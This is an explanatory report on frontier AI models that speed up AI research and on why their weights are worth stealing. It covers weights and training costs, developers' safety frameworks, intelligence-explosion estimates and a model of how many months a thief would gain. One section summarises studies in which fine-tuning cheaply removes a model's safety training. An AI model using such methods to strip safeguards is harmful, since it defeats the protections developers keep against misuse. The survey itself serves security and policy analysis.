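# AI models that speed up AI research, and the protection of their weights from other developers

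## Model weights, AI research and the developers' safety policies

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models. Some other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

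The same companies use their models to help build the next ones, and they hope to automate much more of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. If a rival company, a state laboratory or a criminal group copied the weights of such a model, it would get a capable model and might also be able to use copies of it to build stronger ones.

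### What weights are, and what they cost

Current models are neural networks: layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a weight. A unit multiplies each number arriving from the layer before by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a number on. (The term usually takes in the biases too, which are constants that the units add to their sums.) Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The developer starts from more or less random values, shows the network some examples, measures how wrong its output is, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols, each step replaces a weight w with

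w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Most of the adjustment to a model's weights happens in pre-training, when the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers, to teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse certain requests.

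Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. Inference takes far less computing power than training, although it takes more for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that works on long tasks also needs scaffolding, meaning the software, tools and workflows around it that let it run code, keep notes or search the web. Scaffolding is not part of the weights, so someone who copies only the weights has to build it or find it elsewhere.

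The same international report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cite more exact figures for older models: $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. They put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

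Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. The weights of a model like GPT-4 take up terabytes of storage, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, though a transfer that large is easier to notice than a small one. These are 2024 estimates for models that are now old, and training has become more expensive since then, while copying still only requires a file transfer.

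RAND's researchers single out the weights for this reason. To reproduce them, an outsider would need the computing power, training data and unpublished improvements in method that the developer used. To use a stolen copy, the outsider needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights. The largest models probably require a little more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. The same should hold for stolen weights. An amateur may not be able to do much with a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, but a state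 programme with its own data centres could.

### What a holder of the weights can do that a customer cannot

Some of a developer's safeguards against misuse are in the weights, because the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The rest are in the system around the model. They are filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and the power to close an account. Both kinds apply to paying customers, because every request passes through the developer's servers.

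A thief who copies a model's weights gets its trained refusals but none of the safeguards in the surrounding system. The refusals are weak because the thief can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, with the same update rule that the developer used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing power, using a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers prompted the aligned model to write the harmful examples itself, so an attacker need not collect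 them. Llama 2 is small and old, and doing the same to a current frontier model would cost more, but these results give no reason to think it would cost nearly as much as training one. Google DeepMind wrote in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards."

Customers can get around some of a closed model's protections without holding its weights. They sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and Zhan and colleagues used this kind of access to strip protections from a closed model. But a developer that hosts the altered model can inspect the training examples, monitor what the customer does next and withdraw access, whereas nobody can recall weights once others have copies. Platforms that host open-weight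 models can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working when a hostile actor has the model's weights. Tse and colleagues judge that the most durable method so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a later user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have worked poorly, and in some cases fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it. Filtering may help with pathogens, but it is hard to see how it could help with AI research, because developers want their models to have that skill.

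For the same reason, a thief who wants help with AI research may find few refusals to remove from the model. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are sold to any customer for software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Stealing the weights lets the thief use the model without monitoring or the risk of losing an account, run as many copies as the available chips allow, and freely retrain it for AI research.

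As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND's researchers count at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and they cite press accounts of leaks involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### How AI research is done

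AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making models more capable. Chan and colleagues also count research on safety and security. Much of the work is routine. For example, a team might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. They write and debug the code for a test, gather or generate the data, and train a few small models on the old mix and the new one. The team then evaluates the models by scoring each one on a set of test problems and working out whether any difference is real. Most ideas fail, but the ones that work go into the next large training run. Large runs have to be spread over many machines, and people watch them for signs of failure and step in when needed.

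Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four kinds of work: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Models already take part in all four, to very different degrees. They write a great deal of code. Choosing what to try seems harder for them, and there is less evidence of how well they do it, although Wen and colleagues found that AI systems could predict which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Data on how well models can manage a large training run is also limited.

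The work draws on three inputs: researchers and engineers, who are scarce and expensive; computing power, or compute, which is used for experiments as well as the final training run; and algorithms, which here include the architecture, the training methods and the code that makes them run efficiently. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. They are also what much of the research produces, so later research can build on them. Data matters too, but much of the research on it concerns ways of filtering and generating it, which also count as algorithms here.

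If a model could do a researcher's job, its owner could turn compute into research labour by running copies in parallel and around the clock, if it had enough chips. Chan and colleagues think some speed-up is plausible, but caution that shortages of compute and the practical difficulties of fitting AI into a research team could hold it back.

### The safety policies

The main developers have each published a policy for dealing with severe risks from their own models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Such a policy names the ways a model might cause very serious harm and sets a capability threshold for each, a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer then tests its models to see how close they are to each threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a set of if-then commitments. For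 example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, then stricter protection against misuse and theft should follow.

Three of these policies matter most for AI research. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented as exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. All twelve policies covered safeguards on deployment, eleven covered the security of weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Help with AI research was among the most common concerns, along with biological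 weapons and cyberattacks, though each company has its own name for it and sets its own threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls it "AI Self-improvement."

The policies began as voluntary documents and largely remain so. Developers can rewrite their own policies, and often do. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, and in August OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Laws in California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to publish frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI (2026) responded to the Californian and European rules with a separate document and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

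Dragan and colleagues distinguished deployment safeguards, which keep people from misusing a model that the developer still runs, from security, which keeps anyone from exfiltrating the weights (copying them out of the developer's systems without permission). Most of these policies make the same distinction. The two require different staff and tools. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company confines models to sealed-off computers during training, monitors what they do and reviews them before each wider release. These measures can limit what a model does while OpenAI is running it, but they would not affect a copy running in someone else's data centre.

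A developer can reduce the risk of a model being used to make biological weapons both by refusing customers' dangerous requests and by securing the weights. It can't refuse AI research requests nearly as readily, because customers are paying for help with code and experiments, so it relies more on security. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it recommended particularly high security levels for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI development, arguing that the uncontrolled spread of that ability could outpace society's capacity to adapt.

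Dragan and colleagues acknowledged, however, that strong security measures may slow innovation and narrow access to the models. The harm these measures are meant to prevent is also indirect, since a model that is good at AI research is dangerous mainly because of the models that somebody builds with it. So a developer has to judge how good at AI research a model must be before its weights are worth stealing, and how well to guard them from then on.

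## What it means for a model to speed up AI research

Developers publish several different measures of how much their models help with research. Anthropic, for example, has reported the share of its code that AI writes, the number of lines its engineers merge each day, and how much more productive its staff think they are. None of these figures measures how fast models improve, which matters more to anyone hoping to catch up with a leading developer.

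### Code, productivity, progress and automation

The share of code written by AI is a proportion of lines. Productivity uplift is how much more work researchers get done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Full automation means that AI could do all the research in place of people, at comparable cost. These measures can diverge, although people often treat a high value of one as evidence of the next.

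According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This doesn't mean that engineers got five times as much done. If a model writes all of an engineer's code in a minute, but she spends as long correcting it as she would have spent writing it, the AI share is 100% and the uplift to her productivity is nil. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an influential 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that AI lowered the productivity of experienced open-source developers. They also cite more recent figures from Anthropic, which show that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026,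 while staff put their own uplift at roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

High uplift can also come with little or no acceleration. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, yet algorithms kept improving at a fairly steady rate, so keeping up that pace seems to have taken more and more researchers. If a company stopped hiring and AI tripled the output of its existing staff, the gain might only replace a year of hiring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise suggests that more automation may simply be the next step needed to maintain current progress.

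Progress could also accelerate sharply while people still do some of the research. A company might double its rate of progress with people choosing which projects to pursue and approving each large training run. Full automation would still be some way off, perhaps because choosing projects well is hard for models to learn.

Full automation speeds up research when a company can run more copies of an AI researcher, or faster ones, for the same money. Replacing each human researcher with one AI system of equal ability, speed and cost would leave research output unchanged. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models do.

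Cost is therefore part of the definition. In July 2026 METR published a comparison of human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The Decoder reported that six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised version, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

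In their earlier paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how much of AI research is automated separately from how that automation affects progress. The measures they propose for the first include how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of labour.

### How the remaining human work limits the gain

Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project ten times faster than people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work. The whole goes

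1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Making the AI faster soon stops helping much. If AI did 80% of a 100-day project at a hundred times human speed, the project would still take 20.8 days. No AI speed could bring it below 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5. Giving AI a larger share of the work helps more. If it did 95% of the work at ten times human speed, the project would go almost 7 times faster, and the limit would rise to 20.

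The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. A real team would change the mix. If running tests became very cheap, researchers might test fifty variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which two to try. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If only humans can do a share h of the tasks, and AI labour on all the others is unlimited, research output can rise to at most

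h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times its old level. With h at 0.2 and no substitution at all (σ = 0), the limit is 5, as before. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 62. So Amdahl's law may be far too pessimistic about a team that can reorganise its work. It's hard to say by how much, because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, there is no good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how strongly they would hold back the rest.

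### What it takes to double the rate of progress

These speed-ups are in research work, and converting them into a rate of progress takes another step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a doubled rate of progress in its threshold for AI research and includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 3× and algorithmic efficiency also improves 3×, so that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much compute. Together, these make a 9× effective scale-up.

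Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Growth compounds, so effective compute would increase 9 × 9 = 81× in that year. Measuring progress this way makes sense if multiplying effective compute by the same factor adds about the same amount of ability each time, which has roughly held over many orders of magnitude.

AI help with research can improve algorithms quickly, but it can't build chip factories or data centres nearly as fast. If compute still grows only 3× in the year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 81/3 = 27×. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to make three normal years of progress in one for overall progress to go twice as fast. If compute did not grow at all, they would have to make four years of progress in one.

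How much faster algorithms must improve to double the pace of AI progress depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5× a year for pre-training alone at the frontier to 10× a year for the whole process of building a model. If algorithms improve 10× a year and compute grows 3×, a normal year is a 30× scale-up, and two years' progress in one is 900×. With compute still growing 3×, algorithms would have to improve 300× in that year, which is about two and a half times their usual rate on a log scale.

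Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. One reason is that people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Economists represent this by making the rate of improvement proportional to research effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If all of AI research sped up as much as the project that goes 3.6 times faster, algorithms would improve about 50× in a year with λ at 1, and about 8× with λ at 0.5. Anthropic's example requires 27×.

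### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A model could help build a better one, which could then help even more with the next. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in conflicting ways. Some apply it whenever models help improve models, which they have done for years. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark reserve it for AI that has fully automated its own improvement.

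Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps raising the rate of progress even if human staff and compute do not grow. They argue that Good's conclusion does not follow automatically, because good ideas get harder to find. Developers have already made many of the easy gains in AI. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can only do once.

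The question is whether research labour grows fast enough to make up for this. Most of the models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

rate of improvement = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

S is the level of AI software, including algorithms and data, R is research effort, a is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, better software lets the same chips do more research, so R grows in proportion to S. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

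Researchers usually write the ratio λ/β as r and call it the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each round of progress comes faster than the last if r is above 1, but progress slows down if r is below 1, even if AI does all the work.

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates are close to 1 and rest on poor data, so the true value of r could easily be below 1.

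Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, tried to work out how large the effect would be. They start from full automation, which they define as replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They hold compute constant, assume that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute. They then run simulations with a range of values for three uncertain numbers:

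- Software progress at first goes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit, and r falls to zero along the way.

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of overall AI progress fit into less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. According to the paper, fitting thirty years into one seems out of reach without a major change in how AI works.

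In their estimate of the initial speed-up, thirty copies working at thirty times human speed do 900 times as much thinking, but the median result is software progress only 8 times faster. On their assumptions, 8 years of software progress in one year would count as 4 years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which they estimated partly from surveys of AI researchers. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

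### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. A sceptic would say that a million brilliant researchers would get almost nowhere without chips for experiments. An optimist would expect researchers with limited compute to choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

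Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data. Their key number is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between research compute and thinking labour. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to research effort, as before. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to make further ideas so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff could start the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

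Researchers looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to that change by shifting their spending heavily towards compute, compute and staff are probably good substitutes. The comparison gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

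A second version of the model changes one assumption, so that research depends less on the amount of compute than on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments get more expensive as models grow. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

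The data are too limited to show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not bias the elasticities, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

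The most important question here is whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that research could produce better methods of extrapolation. But some improvements may only show up at frontier scale.

Besides compute, training time and data could constrain progress. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a developer can build a new model from scratch, though the developer can keep improving an existing one through post-training. Data may run short because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage should hurt AI research less than fields such as biology, because a model can try out a change to some code and measure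 the result straight away.

### Estimates for the models of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 index points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The last is how much research effort rises with each index point, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

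1 × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

So each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% a point, which is below the required 15%. Reaching 15% would have taken an uplift of roughly tenfold over the same period.

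The 9% figure may be too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and staff labour is only one input to research, so a given increase in engineers' output raises total research effort by less. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the value of each extra point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

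The result is also sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3×, as one of the estimates they cite suggests, the return to research roughly doubles and the required rise falls to about 7% a point, so the same rough 9% would be enough. Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

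The results of Tadepalli's simulations depend on the same uncertainty. The simulations separate capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. In most other models, enough copies of a weak system can do the work of a strong one, which would imply that some number of first-year students could match the best AI researcher in the world. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress if only efficiency improves, while a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both, but it doesn't require AI to ever take over every task.

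Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These figures describe where current trends would eventually lead, so they don't conflict with the finding that the loop is probably too weak today. They are probably too high, because the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

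An acceleration might also be brief or uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of the process more than others, producing spurts of growth that stall once those parts reach their limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They also think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up progress in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in all areas.

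## Why such a model's weights would be valuable to another AI programme

A model that speeds up research at the company that built it would not necessarily do the same for a thief. The argument that other AI programmes would want its weights, and that this should worry people outside the company, has five premises:

1. The model speeds up AI research.
2. Much of the speed-up travels with the weights.
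3. The thief has the computing power to use it.
4. The thief could not soon get the same help in another way.
5. Faster progress by the thief's programme would be dangerous.

All five are matters of degree, and the answers depend on who steals the model. For example, a group with no chips would get little research out of a stolen model, however much the model had helped its developer.

### Where the argument comes from

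Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained a brief version of this argument in May 2024. It defined two levels of ability in AI research. A model at the lower level could greatly accelerate a leading laboratory's work, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The framework warned that mismanaging such a model could spread cutting-edge AI to malicious actors "by enabling their AI development in turn." A model at the higher level could automate the whole research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour. Anyone with enough computing power could then quickly reach abilities more powerful than any others on the framework's list, which included help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

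The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still has two levels and gives similar reasons for guarding the weights. The theft of a model that accelerates research could have lasting effects on how well society adapts to powerful AI and governs it. If the model could fully automate research, its theft could be catastrophic without an effective defence against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman systems.

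In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that China might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose any lead it had.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft of this kind in a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. In early 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress. Chinese intelligence steals the weights in February, and by August DeepCent has put Agent-2 to work and trained it further. DeepCent is then two months behind, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it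 has fewer chips.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they warn that their guesses become much less certain after 2026. The scenario helps show how the premises fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

### How much faster the thief would work

The speed-ups that developers report today fall well short of Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

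A model could be worth stealing long before it can fully automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for overlooking the possibility that AI research accelerates substantially before AI fully automates it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives start to worry about theft when their model makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, because China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights.

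The thief's gain also depends on the AI models it can already use. Most serious AI programmes have their own coding models or buy access to someone else's. Suppose a stolen model would make the thief's research twice as fast as it would be with no AI, and the thief's existing models already make it 1.6 times as fast. The theft would then speed up the thief's research by a factor of 2/1.6 = 1.25.

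The gain in overall progress would be smaller still, because computing power would keep growing at its usual pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues, like Davidson and Houlden, assume that algorithms account for about half of normal progress. On that assumption, a thief whose algorithmic progress became 50% faster would make overall progress 25% faster.

### How much of the speed-up travels with the weights

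The main objection to this argument appears in Google DeepMind's own framework. In explaining its lower level, Google DeepMind says it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", not from the model alone. If so, the weights matter less, which weakens the case for security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

The weights contain almost none of what an agent needs to run experiments for a developer. The agent needs access to the training code, permission to start jobs on a cluster, and records of earlier experiments so that it doesn't repeat failed ones. It also needs reliable tests, and a person or another agent to check the result and decide what to do with it.

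A thief who had only the weights would need to get the model running efficiently, which would take some work, particularly on chips of a different make from the developer's. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent scrambles to do this after the theft. The thief would also need scaffolding, training data for the next model, and staff who know which tasks they can safely leave to the agents.

A survey of 16 technical staff in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model's surroundings matter. None thought it likely that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the organisational context to set priorities. Colleagues at Anthropic make up for these weaknesses, and a thief's staff would have to do the same in their own organisation.

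The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They all had access to the same model, so the differences must come from their jobs, their ways of working or errors in their estimates. If ways of working explain much of the range, a thief who was new to research with agents might start near the bottom of it.

An established AI programme, however, would already have much of this. It has training code, clusters, tests and researchers who work with agents every day, and it might only need to replace a weaker model with the stolen one. Developers also sell general-purpose coding tools that show what good scaffolding looks like, and the stolen model could help write more scaffolding.

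A state could also steal much of what the weights leave out. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would not help China much "without the underlying recipe", meaning the methods used to make the model. But recipes are easier to steal than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that a month's most important new secrets would fit into about ten kilobytes of text, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. About 1,000 employees of a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. So an intelligence agency that stole the weights might well have the recipe already.

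The objection also weakens as models improve. Google DeepMind raises it for a model that accelerates research but not for one that can do the work of any of its research teams at similar cost. A model that capable could presumably rebuild most of the workflow by itself.

For models below that level, one can make a rough allowance for the workflow. If the developer works s times as fast with the model and a fraction f of the gain travels with the weights, the thief works

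1 + f × (s − 1)

times as fast. With half of the gain travelling, a developer's threefold speed-up becomes twofold for the thief, and a speed-up of 1.5 becomes 1.25. Nobody has measured f.

At first, a thief would probably get no more of a speed-up from the model than its developer does. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can contribute. Tests can understate the danger of a model helping with a weapon, by contrast, because a terrorist group might try harder than a developer's testers to get that help.

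### How many research agents the thief could run

A thief needs a fair number of chips to run even one copy of a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. If a model has three terabytes of weights, the weights alone would fill nearly forty H100s, although newer chips hold more. Once the model is loaded, the same chips can serve many agents at once, because they process requests in batches.

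Beyond that minimum, the number of agents is roughly

chips × share of chips running agents ÷ chips per agent.

The model and the software that serves it largely determine how many chips each agent needs, though faster agents need more. For a given model and speed, the number of agents is therefore proportional to the number of chips.

In June 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to the stolen model, and another 25% for experiments. A programme with half as many chips could run 125,000 copies of the same model if it divided them the same way. A group with a thousandth of OpenBrain's chips could run 250. It could run about 4,200 if it used all its chips, but it would have none left for experiments or training.

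Having fewer agents than the leader may not be a great handicap, because agents duplicate each other's work. In March of the same scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times faster. A thief with half as many agents would still get more than half of the benefit.

A shortage of chips for experiments could be more serious. Whitfill and Wu's estimates point in opposite directions on whether research labour can replace compute. If it can, a stolen model would be especially valuable to a country with able researchers and too few chips. Otherwise, most of the agents running on the stolen model would be idle while they waited for experiments to finish.

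In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, a share equivalent to 3 million H100s. By August 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent has 10% of the world total and its American rival OpenBrain has 20%, and DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's speed. Aschenbrenner is less confident that a shortage of chips would hold China back. He thinks China may be able to build data centres and power plants faster than the United States, in which case matching American models might be enough for it to win.

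### How many months a theft would gain

A thief that is behind the leading developer gets two benefits from a stolen model. It has a frontier model immediately instead of having to catch up first, and it can then do research faster. As a first approximation,

months gained = L + (s − 1) × T

where L is the thief's lag in months, s is its rate of progress with the model compared with its rate without it, and T is the number of months for which it has used the model. The result is in months of progress at the thief's normal pace.

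The following figures are illustrative. They assume a lag of 12 months and compare a modest speed-up with a large one.

| Months of use | Months gained if s = 1.25 | Months gained if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12.75 | 18 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 12 | 15 | 36 |

At first, the whole gain comes from the head start, which is the same in both columns. When s is 3, after six months faster research has added as much as the head start, and after a year it has added twice as much. When s is 1.25, faster research has added only 3 months by the end of the year.

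The formula compares the thief with a programme that carries on at its normal pace. But a programme that is 12 months behind would normally have a comparable model of its own after 12 months, and would then get the same speed-up from it. From that point the theft adds nothing more, so the total gain can't exceed

L + (s − 1) × L = s × L.

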